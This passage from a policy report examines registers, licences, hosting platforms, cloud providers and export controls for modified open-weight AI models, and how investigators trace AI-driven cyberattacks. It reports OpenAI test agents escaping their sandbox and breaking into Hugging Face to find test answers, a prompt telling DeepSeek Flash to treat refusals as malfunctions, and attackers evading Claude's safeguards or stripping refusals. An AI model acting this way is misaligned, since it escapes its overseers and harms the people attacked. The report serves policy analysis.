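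Hobbyists would find the duty to register hardest to meet, but they could provide some of the most useful entries. A hobbyist who merges models and publishes them under a user name might never hear about the rule. Others would hear about it and stop publishing, or ignore it because they thought nobody would check. A hobbyist who did register would give the regulator a real name and the models that went into the merge. In the invented chain from the first section, this would have supplied the missing link between the Canadian clinic's model and the Korean original.

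A foreign company selling a coding assistant based on the model would register if it wanted customers in the country, because they couldn't legally use an unregistered product. The regulator would learn the name of the base model, but would have to take the company's word for it while the weights remained on foreign servers. A company that only published free weights would have no sales to lose, so it would have less reason to register. If it didn't, people who downloaded the weights would be breaking the law, perhaps without knowing it.

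A criminal who strips the model's safeguards to write malware would not register, so the regulator would learn nothing in advance. If police later found the altered model on the criminal's computer, they could add a charge of using an unregistered version. But a more careful criminal could download a stripped version that a security consultant had registered and published. Registration doesn't limit who may use a model, so the download would be legal.

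Hadfield and colleagues accept that most or all of those who register will be harmless. They see this as an advantage, because anyone who avoids such a simple duty may deserve a closer look. That reasoning works for a small group of large companies, but poorly for derivative models. In 2026, about 0.2% of the models on Hugging Face had tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. If people registered half of the other models and none of these, the stripped models would still make up only about 0.4% of the unregistered total. If people registered 99% of the others, the share would rise to 17%. Compliance that high is unlikely when only about a quarter of models have any base-model information. Many people who make stripped models also aren't criminals.

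### How many entries would there be?

The number of models on Hugging Face grew by about 442,000 between March and late October 2026, or roughly 60,000 a month. Nearly all of the new models are probably derivatives. In September and October, the Chinese authorities completed 357 filings and registrations, or about 180 a month.

| Who has to register | New entries a month if everyone complies | Compared with China's recent pace |
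|---|---|---|
| Everyone who publishes a model on Hugging Face | About 60,000 | 340 times |
| Everyone who publishes a stripped model or a compressed copy of one | About 1,100 | 6 times |
| Only those who publish an original stripped model | About 340 | 2 times |

The estimates for stripped models use 10a Labs' count from late 2025 and early 2026, and assume that people kept making compressed copies at the same rate. None of the figures includes private derivatives, which nobody can count.

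If officials spent 15 minutes on each of the 60,000 new entries, they would need about 110 full-time staff to keep up. In 15 minutes they could do little more than check that the form was complete. An automatic register would be much cheaper, but its entries would be no more reliable than the labels on Hugging Face unless officials checked a sample and penalised false entries.

China's full filing takes more work per case, and in 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the regulator was already struggling to keep up. The regulator had approved just 190 models by then and was considering limiting full reviews to the riskiest ones.

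A narrower register could still cover many users. McKernon and colleagues note that American drug regulators require companies that only repackage or relabel drugs to register. Three groups that repackage AI models account for over a fifth of downloads of recent models on Hugging Face. Registering these three groups would take almost no work and would give officials a contact for many of the copies people use.

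### The case for registration

The strongest argument for registration is that it would create an offence that is simple to prove. Prosecutors would need to show that the law covered the model, that the defendant used or distributed it, and that it wasn't on the register. They would not have to prove that a modifier meant to help criminals or that the model had injured anyone. They might be able to stop a commercial service such as Luciferus by proving that it used an unregistered stripped model, even if nobody could find a victim.

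The first of these points could still be difficult to prove. A modifier might claim that its model descended from a small base model that the law doesn't cover. Police could test this claim if they had seized the weights, but if they had only the model's answers, as Sophos did with Luciferus, the evidence might be too weak for a criminal court.

A register would also help people who have done nothing wrong, such as the hospital that gets a warning about its base model. McKernon and colleagues point out that companies in other industries must name someone who can accept legal papers. If modifiers had to do the same, a person harmed by a derivative would at least know where to send a claim.

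### Cost, privacy and the drift towards licensing

Failing to register would be easy to prove, but people could also do it by accident. Students and researchers who forgot to register would be easier to find than criminals, since they publish under their own names. A regulator under pressure to show results might pursue them first. Even if everyone complied, an hour of paperwork would matter little to a hospital but might take a hobbyist longer than merging the models did.

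Registration can also turn into stricter control. McKernon and colleagues write that their register isn't a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they list licensing, restricted access and compulsory off-switches among the policies it could support. China's older algorithm register let companies file within ten working days after launching a service. When the authorities applied the same legal wording to generative AI, they began testing models before launch. Other countries could prevent this by writing into law that a complete entry takes effect at once, without an official's consent.

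Privacy is harder to protect. A register of modifiers would record who had removed a model's refusals and why. Chinese law requires chatbots to reflect "core socialist values", and the people Bit Wise interviewed agreed that officials' tests would focus on content. A government with such rules could use the register to find people who had retrained a model to discuss forbidden subjects. Making the entries confidential would hide them from the public, but not from the government or anyone who hacked the register.

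Exempting private and small-scale use would spare most hobbyists and researchers from registering, and would make the register cheaper to run. But it would also exempt someone who removes the safeguards from a powerful model at home and never shares it.

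## Can hosting sites, licences and cloud providers enforce the rules?

Hosting platforms, licences and cloud companies can help enforce rules against people who publish models under a traceable name, sell access to them or need rented hardware. They can do very little about someone who has already downloaded the weights and runs them at home. Governments still have good reason to work through the platforms and cloud companies, because there are few of them and a regulator can't contact everyone who has modified a model on a site like Hugging Face.

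California's AI Transparency Act relies on licences and hosting platforms to protect hidden labels in AI-generated images, video and audio. The Act doesn't restrict removing a model's refusals, but a legislature could use the same methods to restrict that.

### Revoking a licence

The original Act, which California passed in 2024 as SB 942, applied to "covered providers", meaning makers of generative AI systems that had more than a million monthly users and were open to the public in California. Their systems had to put a "latent disclosure" in every image, video or sound recording they generated, but not in text. The disclosure is a label that software can read but people don't normally notice, and it gives the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and a unique identifier.

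A company that runs its own image generator can label all its output, but a developer that publishes a model's weights can't, because anyone who runs the model can switch the labelling off. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* therefore required providers to include a term in their contracts obliging licensees to keep the labelling working. If a provider learned that a licensee had disabled it, the provider had to "revoke the license within 96 hours" and the licensee had to stop using the system. The rule took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026).

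By then the legislature was already rewriting the law. A draft of a new bill, SB 1000, removed the million-user threshold, which would have extended the rule to small developers, and shortened the deadline to 72 hours. In late June, GitHub objected jointly with Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs, which makes the Flux image generators. GitHub explained that open-source licences are meant to be perpetual and irrevocable so that programmers can build on one another's work without fear of losing permission later. The four also argued that revocation was unnecessary because the law applied directly to anyone who modified and deployed a system. They preferred the approach in an EU code of practice, which only requires open-source developers to describe good practice in their documentation.

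The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that promotes free software, disagreed. Kühn (2026) pointed out in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature* that GitHub hadn't named a single model whose distribution the law would prevent. He argued that the AI systems in wide use aren't free software, since they run on companies' servers with secret code. Permissive licences such as MIT also let a distributor add terms, such as a right to end the licence.

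Kühn's last argument concerned the GPL, a family of "copyleft" licences that require people to share modified versions on the same terms. Anyone who breaks the GPL's conditions loses the permissions it grants, and anyone who can't meet both those conditions and their other legal duties must stop distributing the software. So even the best-known free software licence is irrevocable only for people who comply with it.

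Kühn is right about the GPL, but his other arguments are weaker for open-weight models. Black Forest Labs has released a version of Flux under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that grants "irrevocable" rights. The company could add a new term to its next release, but not to copies that people already have. A business in, say, Poland also can't rely as much on a licence that the developer must be able to cancel when a user breaks a Californian labelling law.

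### What SB 1000 finally requires

The governor signed SB 1000 on 30 September 2026 and it took effect immediately, so the original revocation rule had lasted about two months. The enacted text gives the developer an alternative to ending the licence (CalMatters, 2026).

| | Original Act | Summer draft of SB 1000 | SB 1000 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is a covered provider | Makers of systems with over a million monthly users | Makers of any system open to the public in California | Same as the draft |
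| What the provider does about a licensee it knows has broken the rule | Revokes the licence within 96 hours | Ends the licence within 72 hours, if the licensee is identifiable | Ends the licence or sends a notice within 72 hours, if the licensee is identifiable |
| What the licensee does | Stops using the system | Stops using or sharing it, including copies and modified versions | After a notice, fixes the system or stops using and sharing it, and reports back within 96 hours |

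A provider that discovers a violation on a Monday morning could wait until Thursday morning to notify the licensee, which would then have until the following Monday morning to respond. If the licensee doesn't respond, or admits it took neither required step, the provider must report it to California's Attorney General.

This largely resolves the dispute about irrevocable licences. A developer that used Apache 2.0 can keep the licence unchanged and send the licensee a notice. The law then requires the licensee to fix the system or stop using it, whatever the licence allows. The four companies didn't get everything they wanted, because a note in the documentation isn't enough once a developer knows about a particular violation.

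Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) summarises the new process as notice, remediation and reporting. The final version of the bill, like an earlier draft, says that developers don't have to monitor anyone for violations. TechNet, a technology industry group, had still complained that the earlier draft left developers to police their licensees, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026).

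A developer will know about few violations, because it can look at derivatives on public hosting platforms and read complaints but can't see private copies. It may know a modifier only by a user name, and the Act doesn't specify whether that makes the modifier "identifiable". A court might well decide that it does if the developer can message the account. But the Attorney General of California could do little about a modifier who lives abroad and ignores the message.

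The penalty is $5,000 per violation. For a covered provider, each day counts as a separate violation, so a month's delay could cost about $150,000. The daily rule doesn't mention licensees, but a licensee who publishes a modified image generator may also be a covered provider, since the definition includes anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a publicly accessible system. If fine-tuning counts as producing a system, a student who publishes a small derivative has the same labelling duties as OpenAI. The compute thresholds in other AI laws were meant to avoid this. The Act helps small providers a little by letting them direct users to someone else's tool for checking labels.

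SB 1000 also dropped a clause that let officials seek a court order against a licensee that kept using the system after losing its licence. Officials can still seek the $5,000 penalty, but a court order to take down a model would be more useful to a victim than a fine. Other Californian laws may allow officials to seek one.

Someone who wants an unlabelled image may not need to modify the model. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, screenshots, file compression and ordinary editing software can remove watermarks fairly easily. People can also fake a watermark by passing a real photograph through an AI system that adds the label and changes nothing else. The licence rule is therefore most useful against companies that would otherwise openly sell unlabelled image generators, and much less so against a person making a few deepfakes.

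### What does a hosting platform "know"?

From 1 January 2027, under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025), hosting platforms must not "knowingly make available" a generative AI system that doesn't add the required labels. The rule covers any website or app, whatever its size and whether or not it charges, from which Californians can download a model's weights or source code. It applies to a university that offers one image model for download as well as to Hugging Face.

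SB 1000 kept this rule but extended it to many more systems. When only systems with a million users had to add labels, a platform could have checked the few companies involved. Now the rule could cover almost any image, video or audio model, wherever its maker lives.

Because of the word "knowingly", the law doesn't cover any model that the platform hasn't examined and nobody has complained about. It doesn't require platforms to test uploads or ask uploaders whether the labelling works. A platform might even decide it is safer not to test, because a test could give it the knowledge that makes it liable. A court might treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but a platform with more than three million models could plausibly reply that it hadn't yet examined most of them.

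Once a researcher sends Hugging Face evidence that a model produces unlabelled videos, the company can hardly deny knowing about it. In practice the rule will probably work like copyright takedowns, in which the platform acts mainly on other people's reports. That could be effective against popular models, which many people look at, but weak against obscure ones.

The software that runs a model, rather than the weights file, usually adds the label. If the law is read as applying to the weights alone, nearly every downloadable image generator breaks it, and every platform knows this. If it is read as applying to the weights together with the developer's software, a model can comply on the platform even though a user can download it and quickly remove the labelling code. The second reading is more sensible. The requirement to add labels applies only "to the extent it is technically feasible",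 which gives developers some protection, but nobody has yet tested in court how far that protection goes for open weights.

Platforms also face lower fines than developers. The daily penalty rule names covered providers, large online platforms and makers of cameras and similar devices, but not model hosting platforms. If Hugging Face knowingly left one unlabelled model online for a month, it might owe $5,000, while the model's developer might owe $150,000. A platform that ignored complaints about a thousand models could still face $5 million if a court counted each model as a separate violation.

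### Hugging Face's own rules

A hosting platform can remove a model without waiting for a law. It holds the files, the model card and the uploader's account details, and can run the model to see what it does. But it can't see what people do with a copy after downloading it.

Hugging Face's content policy, as copied in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, restricts material "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content meant to transmit or generate malicious code. These rules are easiest to apply when the file itself is dangerous. Dobler (2026) reports in *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware* that Hugging Face blocked the five malicious models that came to light in November 2026.

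Models without safeguards are harder to judge under this policy, because someone who removes a model's refusals hasn't necessarily designed it for attacks. In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed, whose name advertised it for offensive cyber use. Stokel-Walker found that in November the same maker still had several "unrestricted" or "abliterated" models on the site. One was another version of GLM-5.3, which users could download after accepting conditions. Its maker claimed it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests.

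The name doesn't fully explain the decision. Other makers' models that were openly marketed for cyberattacks also remained online. The makers of one GLM-5.3 derivative claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware and keyloggers (programs that record what a victim types). That seems a clearer breach of the policy than a provocative name. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it removed one model and kept the others. It may have acted on a complaint about that model alone, or it may still be deciding which models to allow.

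Cost is probably not the main obstacle to checking for missing safeguards. By the estimate in the section on legal duties, putting 1,000 short requests to a model with 70 billion weights takes a single data-centre chip about 35 seconds. If all of the roughly 60,000 models added to Hugging Face each month were that large, testing them would take

$$60{,}000 \times 35 \text{ seconds} \approx 580 \text{ chip-hours}$$

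Real tests are much less efficient because the software has to load each model and generate its answers one token at a time. But even if they took 100 times as much computing time, they would cost less than $120,000 a month at $2 per chip-hour. Most uploads have fewer than 70 billion weights, and many aren't chatbots.

Such a test would show which models comply with harmful requests, but not who has a good reason to use them. Hugging Face would still have to decide whether to delete the models that comply, label them or limit access to people who identify themselves. Limiting access would keep them available to security consultants and give the platform some record of who downloaded them. It would also leave a private company to decide who counts as a legitimate researcher.

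On 3 September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), promised in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the site would remain an open platform and support open models "from every model builder". He also said that he had recently co-written an open letter in favour of open weights. His promise about the site leaves room for stricter moderation, because the company could remove some derivatives and still support every developer.

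Nvidia's ownership of Hugging Face could make enforcement easier, since Nvidia has far more money and much more to lose in a dispute with the American government. But Nvidia also sells the chips on which people run open models, so it profits when more of these models are available. A regulator would be unwise to rely on its goodwill alone.

### Moving to another host

A model removed from one platform can reappear on another. In May 2025, after pressure from payment processors, the image-model site Civitai announced a ban on models of real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users organised on the chat service Discord, downloaded the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face. Civitai had given the original uploaders a short period before removal, and this gave other users time to copy the models.

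The payment processors got Civitai to change its policy without access to the models. They could see only that they were handling payments for a site with a reputation for sexual deepfakes, and they could threaten to stop. That threat works against a business that needs card payments, but not against volunteers who share files for free, as the archivists did.

Removal still has some value. A teenager who wants a deepfake of a classmate may look on a well-known site and give up if it has nothing suitable. A determined user will try another site or a file-sharing network, as people did with Meta's leaked LLaMA weights. To reach these users as well, regulators would need several large platforms to act at about the same time and share hashes of the files they remove. Hashes would miss altered copies, so the platforms would also need to compare the weights.

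### What a cloud provider can see

A cloud provider rents out computers, while an inference provider runs a model and sells its answers, so the inference provider can see much more of what its customers do.

| Company | What it can normally see | What it normally can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting platform | The weights, the uploader's account and the number of downloads | What anyone does with a downloaded copy |
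| Cloud provider | The customer's account and payments, the number of chips, how long they run, and the amount of network traffic | Which model the customer runs, or what it is asked |
| Inference provider | The model, each request and each answer | The person behind a false account or a reseller |

Cloud providers could technically inspect many rented machines more closely, but their contracts and privacy rules usually limit this. Customers can also encrypt their files, and some data-centre chips encrypt data in memory, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Hospitals and banks rent computers on the understanding that the provider won't read their data. If a law made providers search every machine for unofficial models, the searches would expose far more patient records than evidence of planned crimes.

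A cloud provider can learn little from hardware use about what a customer is doing with a model. A trillion-weight model compressed to half a terabyte would need at least seven chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At $2 an hour each, seven chips cost about $340 a day to rent. The provider would see them in more or less continuous use, just as it would if a company were running a customer-service chatbot. Removing a model's refusals takes so little computing that the provider would be unlikely to notice it.

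Governments could instead require cloud companies to find out who their customers are, much as banks must. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify the identities of foreign customers. They would also have had to report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

The proposal's identity checks came from an order President Trump signed at the end of his first term, and its reports on AI training came from President Biden's October 2023 order on AI. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes that the government has since repealed Biden's order. The Commerce Department had not issued a final rule by mid-2025, and it is unclear whether it still plans to.

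Even in its original form, the proposal would have done little about most derivative models. The reporting duty applied to large training runs, and stripping a model's safeguards doesn't require one. The identity checks would have been more useful, since they would have linked a name to the rented machine even if the provider never learned what ran on it. But they covered only foreign customers, so a criminal in the United States would have faced no new check. A criminal abroad could have avoided them by using a stolen identity, a dishonest reseller or a non-US cloud company.

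Inference providers are better placed to enforce rules on what a model may do. They choose which models to offer, and they can filter requests and close the accounts of customers who keep asking for malware. But some providers advertise that they lack these controls. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that offers modified versions of GLM-5.3 and other models through a website and an API. The company markets them for offensive cyber operations and for testing the security of other systems. Customers can add their own guardrails.

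One of the company's founders argues that defenders need to imitate attackers to keep up with them. Andrew Yoon of CivAI expects people to use such services to cause harm. Both could be right about different customers. A government could require the company to verify its customers and keep records without banning the service, and a security firm would have little trouble showing what it does. Because the company sells openly under its own name, regulators would know where to send the order, which they wouldn't with an anonymous seller on a hacking forum.

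People can avoid both kinds of provider by running a model on their own hardware. This is easy for small models and expensive for the largest ones, so cloud rules mainly affect people who want the most capable models but can't afford the machines to run them. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) mentions a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research an attack on Trump Tower. The Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit, knew about this because the person discussed it online. If the model ran locally, no hosting platform, cloud company or developer would have seen the conversation.

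### Export controls before and after publication

Export controls let a government require a licence before a company sends certain goods or technology abroad. They can cut off access to a hosted model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, even one inside the United States, access to its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

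*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to add safeguards. It argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while people could get similar capabilities elsewhere. The legal basis was also uncertain because, according to Harvard Law Review, it is unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt.

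The episode also shows that identity checks are much harder than they sound. Anthropic controlled every account and request, yet couldn't separate foreigners from Americans quickly enough to keep the service running. A developer of open weights has no accounts or requests to control, so a similar letter wouldn't affect the copies already in circulation.

American rules have tended to leave published weights alone. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which controlled exports of chips and of the weights of the most powerful models, with a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations of training compute. *The Open Weight Paradox* explains that the rule did not apply to "published" models, meaning those available to the public without restrictions on passing them on. A developer would therefore have needed permission to send unpublished weights to some countries, but not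 to release the same weights to the whole world. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

A control on weights that anyone can download would be almost impossible to enforce, which helps explain an exemption that looks perverse. Khawam (2026), a former State Department lawyer, accepts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. He argues that export controls can still work, but only at chokepoints where a government can still stop something from passing.

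Chips are the clearest example of something a government can still stop. Copying a model costs almost nothing, but running a very large one takes expensive hardware that a factory has to make. Controls on chips could limit how many people in a sanctioned country run the largest models, or how quickly a company there trains the next one. They would not stop someone from running a compressed model on a laptop. Smugglers and foreign cloud companies can weaken chip controls, which is one reason to combine them with identity checks on people who rent machines.

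The other opportunity comes before a developer publishes the weights. The strongest open-weight models in late 2026 come from China, and the Chinese government, unlike the United States, can use export controls to stop a Chinese company from publishing its weights. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would cover restricted models that a company deploys overseas, but not foreigners' access through a website or API.

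The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or research papers. Other open-source exports would go through a simpler licensing process. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, as ChinaTalk explains in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

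The draft's effect on open-weight models depends largely on how officials use the simplified licence. If they approve every application in a few days, little will change. If they examine how dangerous a model would be if its refusals were removed, they could hold back the next GLM before anyone outside China has a copy. They could also hold back a model for commercial or political reasons. Either way, the exemption for public technology would let people who already have the weights of GLM-5.3 or Qwen keep modifying them.

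## After a large-scale incident, how would investigators find who was responsible?

Investigators can find the source of an AI-driven attack within days if the model ran on the servers of a company that kept logs and compared them with the victim's logs. If the attacker ran a modified open-weight model on private machines, many of those logs would not exist. Police would then have to rely on the evidence they use in other computer crimes, such as server records, payments and informants. They might catch the attacker without identifying the model.

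### From the damage to a person

Tracing an incident through the model takes six steps, each with its own evidence.

| What investigators need to establish | Useful evidence | Who has it | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI model took part | Logs of the intruder's actions; prompts or agent software left on a server | The victim; companies whose servers the attacker used | The attacker deletes the logs, or the victim never kept them |
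| Which model it was | The weights, a settings file or a record of requests | The operator; the model's provider, if it has one | The operator renames the model or wipes the machine |
| What the model was made from | Model card, file hashes, provenance test | The hosting platform and the original developer | The modifier leaves the base-model field blank, or there are no weights to test |
| Who published it | The uploader's account and network address | The hosting platform | The uploader gives false details, or people pass the file around privately |
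| Who ran it | Request logs, server rentals, seized devices | The model's provider, cloud companies, the operator | The operator uses a private machine, a reseller or a stolen account |
| Which person or company that is | Payments, identity checks, company records, witnesses | Banks, cloud companies, governments | The operator uses a stolen identity or lives in a country that won't help |

The last two steps are separate because investigators may know an operator only as an account name or a rented server. Even the first step can be difficult, because criminals used automated tools long before they had language models. An intruder who tries hundreds of methods at once and rewrites their own code when one fails is probably using AI, but a skilled team could leave similar traces.

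The middle steps often don't help investigators catch the person who used the model, because the model's publisher may know no more about the attacker than the victim does.

### How OpenAI learned that it had attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 Hugging Face established that an AI had broken into its systems, but couldn't tell which AI it was. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intruder that carried out many thousands of actions through a swarm of short-lived computing environments. Staff used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days, and worked out what the intruder had done and which credentials (passwords and access keys) it had taken.

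Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyze the attack with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked requests containing real attack code. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. The analysis did not identify the attacker's model, and Hugging Face did not know whether it was a hosted model that someone had manipulated or an unrestricted open-weight one. The company reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

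The intruder was a group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability. The agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but on 8 July they reached it through a flaw in Artifactory, a program that OpenAI used to distribute software packages internally. They inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to their test, and broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July.

OpenAI's staff didn't know this when they read about the breach. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory. Investigators traced it to an account with an outside storage service, where the agents had been leaving files. The files included Hugging Face credentials.

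On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel those credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. OpenAI (2026) announced the finding on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure and ten days after the break-in began.

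The two companies solved the case by comparing records. OpenAI had found the credentials but didn't know at first that an intruder had used them against Hugging Face. Hugging Face had found the server's name but apparently hadn't connected it with OpenAI. If either company had deleted its logs or refused to talk, the other would have had much less evidence.

Luck also played a part, because the alert on 19 July came from a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems, which had not contributed to the Hugging Face breach. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken far longer to start investigating.

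Once OpenAI knew where to look, it could reconstruct the attack in great detail. Its report attributes most of the intrusion to an unreleased research model and some actions to GPT-5.6 Sol. Much of this account comes from OpenAI, whose own models did the damage, although it had the security firm CrowdStrike validate key findings and asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour.

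### The espionage campaign on Anthropic's service

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and spent about ten days working out how far it went, closing the hackers' accounts as it found them and warning the targets.

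Because the hackers used a hosted model, Anthropic had a record of what they asked and how Claude replied. A victim's logs would show the intruder's actions but not the instructions given to Claude. Anthropic's record showed that the hackers had broken the attacks into innocent-looking tasks and told Claude they worked for a security company. It also showed mistakes, such as Claude reporting passwords that didn't work. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at four to six important decisions in each campaign.

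Anthropic had high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. But it named no individual and published little evidence that outsiders could use to check the claim.

Companies that host models can sometimes get closer to identifying a person. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) describes a later set of cases from Anthropic, including a Russian-aligned spying campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who were producing exploits. Anthropic probably needed more than a network address to identify the second group as undergraduates.

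### If the attacker runs the model privately

If the espionage group had run a modified open-weight model on its own machines, Anthropic would have had no accounts to close or request logs to read. Nobody outside the group could have detected the campaign from its prompts in September. The victims' logs and the records of any company that rented servers to the group would still exist. The prompts and answers might also exist, but only on the attackers' machines.

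Investigators sometimes find the machines used in an attack because the attackers are careless. In November 2026 the security company Malbear Labs described an AI agent that had spent more than two weeks attacking a European telecoms provider and 13 organisations that used its infrastructure. *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Malbear found the attacker's working folder, which contained more than 70 transcripts of the agent's sessions, during a routine search for folders exposed on the internet.

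The transcripts gave Malbear the kind of detail Anthropic had from its own service. They identified the model as DeepSeek Flash and included a prompt of about 78,000 characters telling it to treat any refusal as a malfunction. They also contained the operator's instructions, in Chinese, which set a target network and put three machines off limits. But Malbear could conclude only that the activity was consistent with an operator of Chinese origin, and did not link the attack to a government.

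The attacker had manipulated DeepSeek Flash with a prompt, so there may have been no derivative model to trace. If the operator used DeepSeek's own service, the company could look for an account with matching requests. If the operator ran a downloaded copy, no such account would exist, and even identifying the model with certainty would lead investigators only to DeepSeek.

A Taiwanese case is much closer to what worries regulators. *BOSSAI*, published by the security company Acronis on 4 November 2026, describes a network of 12 AI agents that one operator used to target hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. Acronis confirmed breaches at universities and emergency services. Commercial models helped to build the system but repeatedly refused to carry out attacks, and some responded with requests for proof that the work was legal. The operator then switched to abliterated models run on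 local machines. These models were less capable and made many mistakes.

BOSSAI is one of the few investigations to connect real break-ins with someone using models stripped of their safeguards, though how much those models contributed is unclear. The operator also used commercial models, whose providers may have kept account records and a list of refused requests. An attacker who wants the best tools may therefore leave more evidence than one who uses only a stripped model.

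### From a funeral dispute to the suspected hackers

Taiwanese police found the suspects in the BOSSAI case through a quarrel between a funeral operator and a bereaved family. The operator, whose company wasn't registered, had allegedly claimed that a public agency had sent him to help with the funeral. 詹 (2026), in *非法殯葬業者勾結駭客 AI入侵消防系統截聽救護通訊*, reports that officers came to the scene in September, searched him and arrested him after finding an illegal drug.

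Prosecutors then asked how he had learned of the death so quickly. They suspect that hackers had been stealing ambulance dispatch records, including reports of cardiac arrests, since April and selling them to funeral businesses. According to 報新聞's *駭入消防救護系統、截聽派遣無線電搶喪葬生意 中壢警溯源再逮4人2人羈押* (2026), investigators compared unusual connections to the emergency systems with the suspects' internet use and other digital evidence. They took just over two months from the first arrest to find three suspected hackers and a man who had allegedly sold the group radios for listening to ambulance crews.

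張 (2026) explains in *駭客入侵消防救護系統！賣OHCA資訊協助殯葬業搶大體 桃園消防局：已調整安全機制* that the suspected hackers had gone through rented servers outside Taiwan. This didn't protect them once police had found their alleged customer. Officers searched eight places and seized computers and phones. None of the evidence police described depended on knowing which base model the hackers had used.

It's still uncertain how closely the criminal case matches Acronis' investigation. Both involve a system called BOSSAI and stolen emergency records, but Acronis describes one operator working alone, while prosecutors suspect three hackers. The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026) names Taipei, but the criminal case concerns the national fire agency and the city of Taoyuan. Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* cautions that Acronis'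 findings don't prove the suspects took part in every operation. No court had convicted them by mid-November.

Lee, of the Institute for Security and Technology, argues in *Dark models* (2026) that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. The telecoms and BOSSAI cases show that running a model privately doesn't always prevent detection. But they are the cases most likely to become public, because one attacker left a folder open and the other group's alleged customer got into a fight. A more careful attacker with a similar model might not appear in any report.

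### An invented attack on hospitals

Suppose ransomware, malware that locks computers until the owner pays, shuts down 60 European hospitals in one night. The attacker used an open-weight model with its refusals removed. A stranger had published the model under a user name, and ten thousand people had downloaded it. The attacker ran it at home and reached the hospitals through rented servers.

An AI agent appears to have carried out the attack, because the hospitals' logs show that the intruder worked on hundreds of machines at once and corrected failed commands within seconds. Police find a settings file containing the name of a model on one of the rented servers. They download that model from the hosting platform, compare its weights with those of likely base models and identify which one it was built from with very little doubt. They trace the uploader, a student in another country who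 has never heard of the attacker.

Police have now identified the model, its base model and its publisher, but they still can't tell which of its 10,000 users attacked the hospitals with it.

The table puts numbers on this search. They are illustrative, not measurements, and each percentage assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

| Step | Chance that it succeeds | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
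| Establish that an AI took part | 80% | 80% |
| Identify the model | 50% | 40% |
| Identify its base model | 90% | 36% |
| Find who published it | 60% | 22% |
| Find who ran it | 10% | 2.2% |
| Connect the operator to a real person or company | 70% | 1.5% |

The chance of getting through all six steps is the product of the separate chances:

$$0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.6 \times 0.1 \times 0.7 \approx 0.015$$

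Most of these six steps would probably succeed if police got that far, but police would trace the incident to a person only about one time in 66 because every step has to succeed. Even if each step had a 90% chance, all six would succeed only 53% of the time.

Better records of model ancestry would make little difference, because the main difficulty is finding one user among thousands. Even if a complete register and a perfect provenance test raised the third and fourth steps to 100%, the final figure would rise to only 2.8%.

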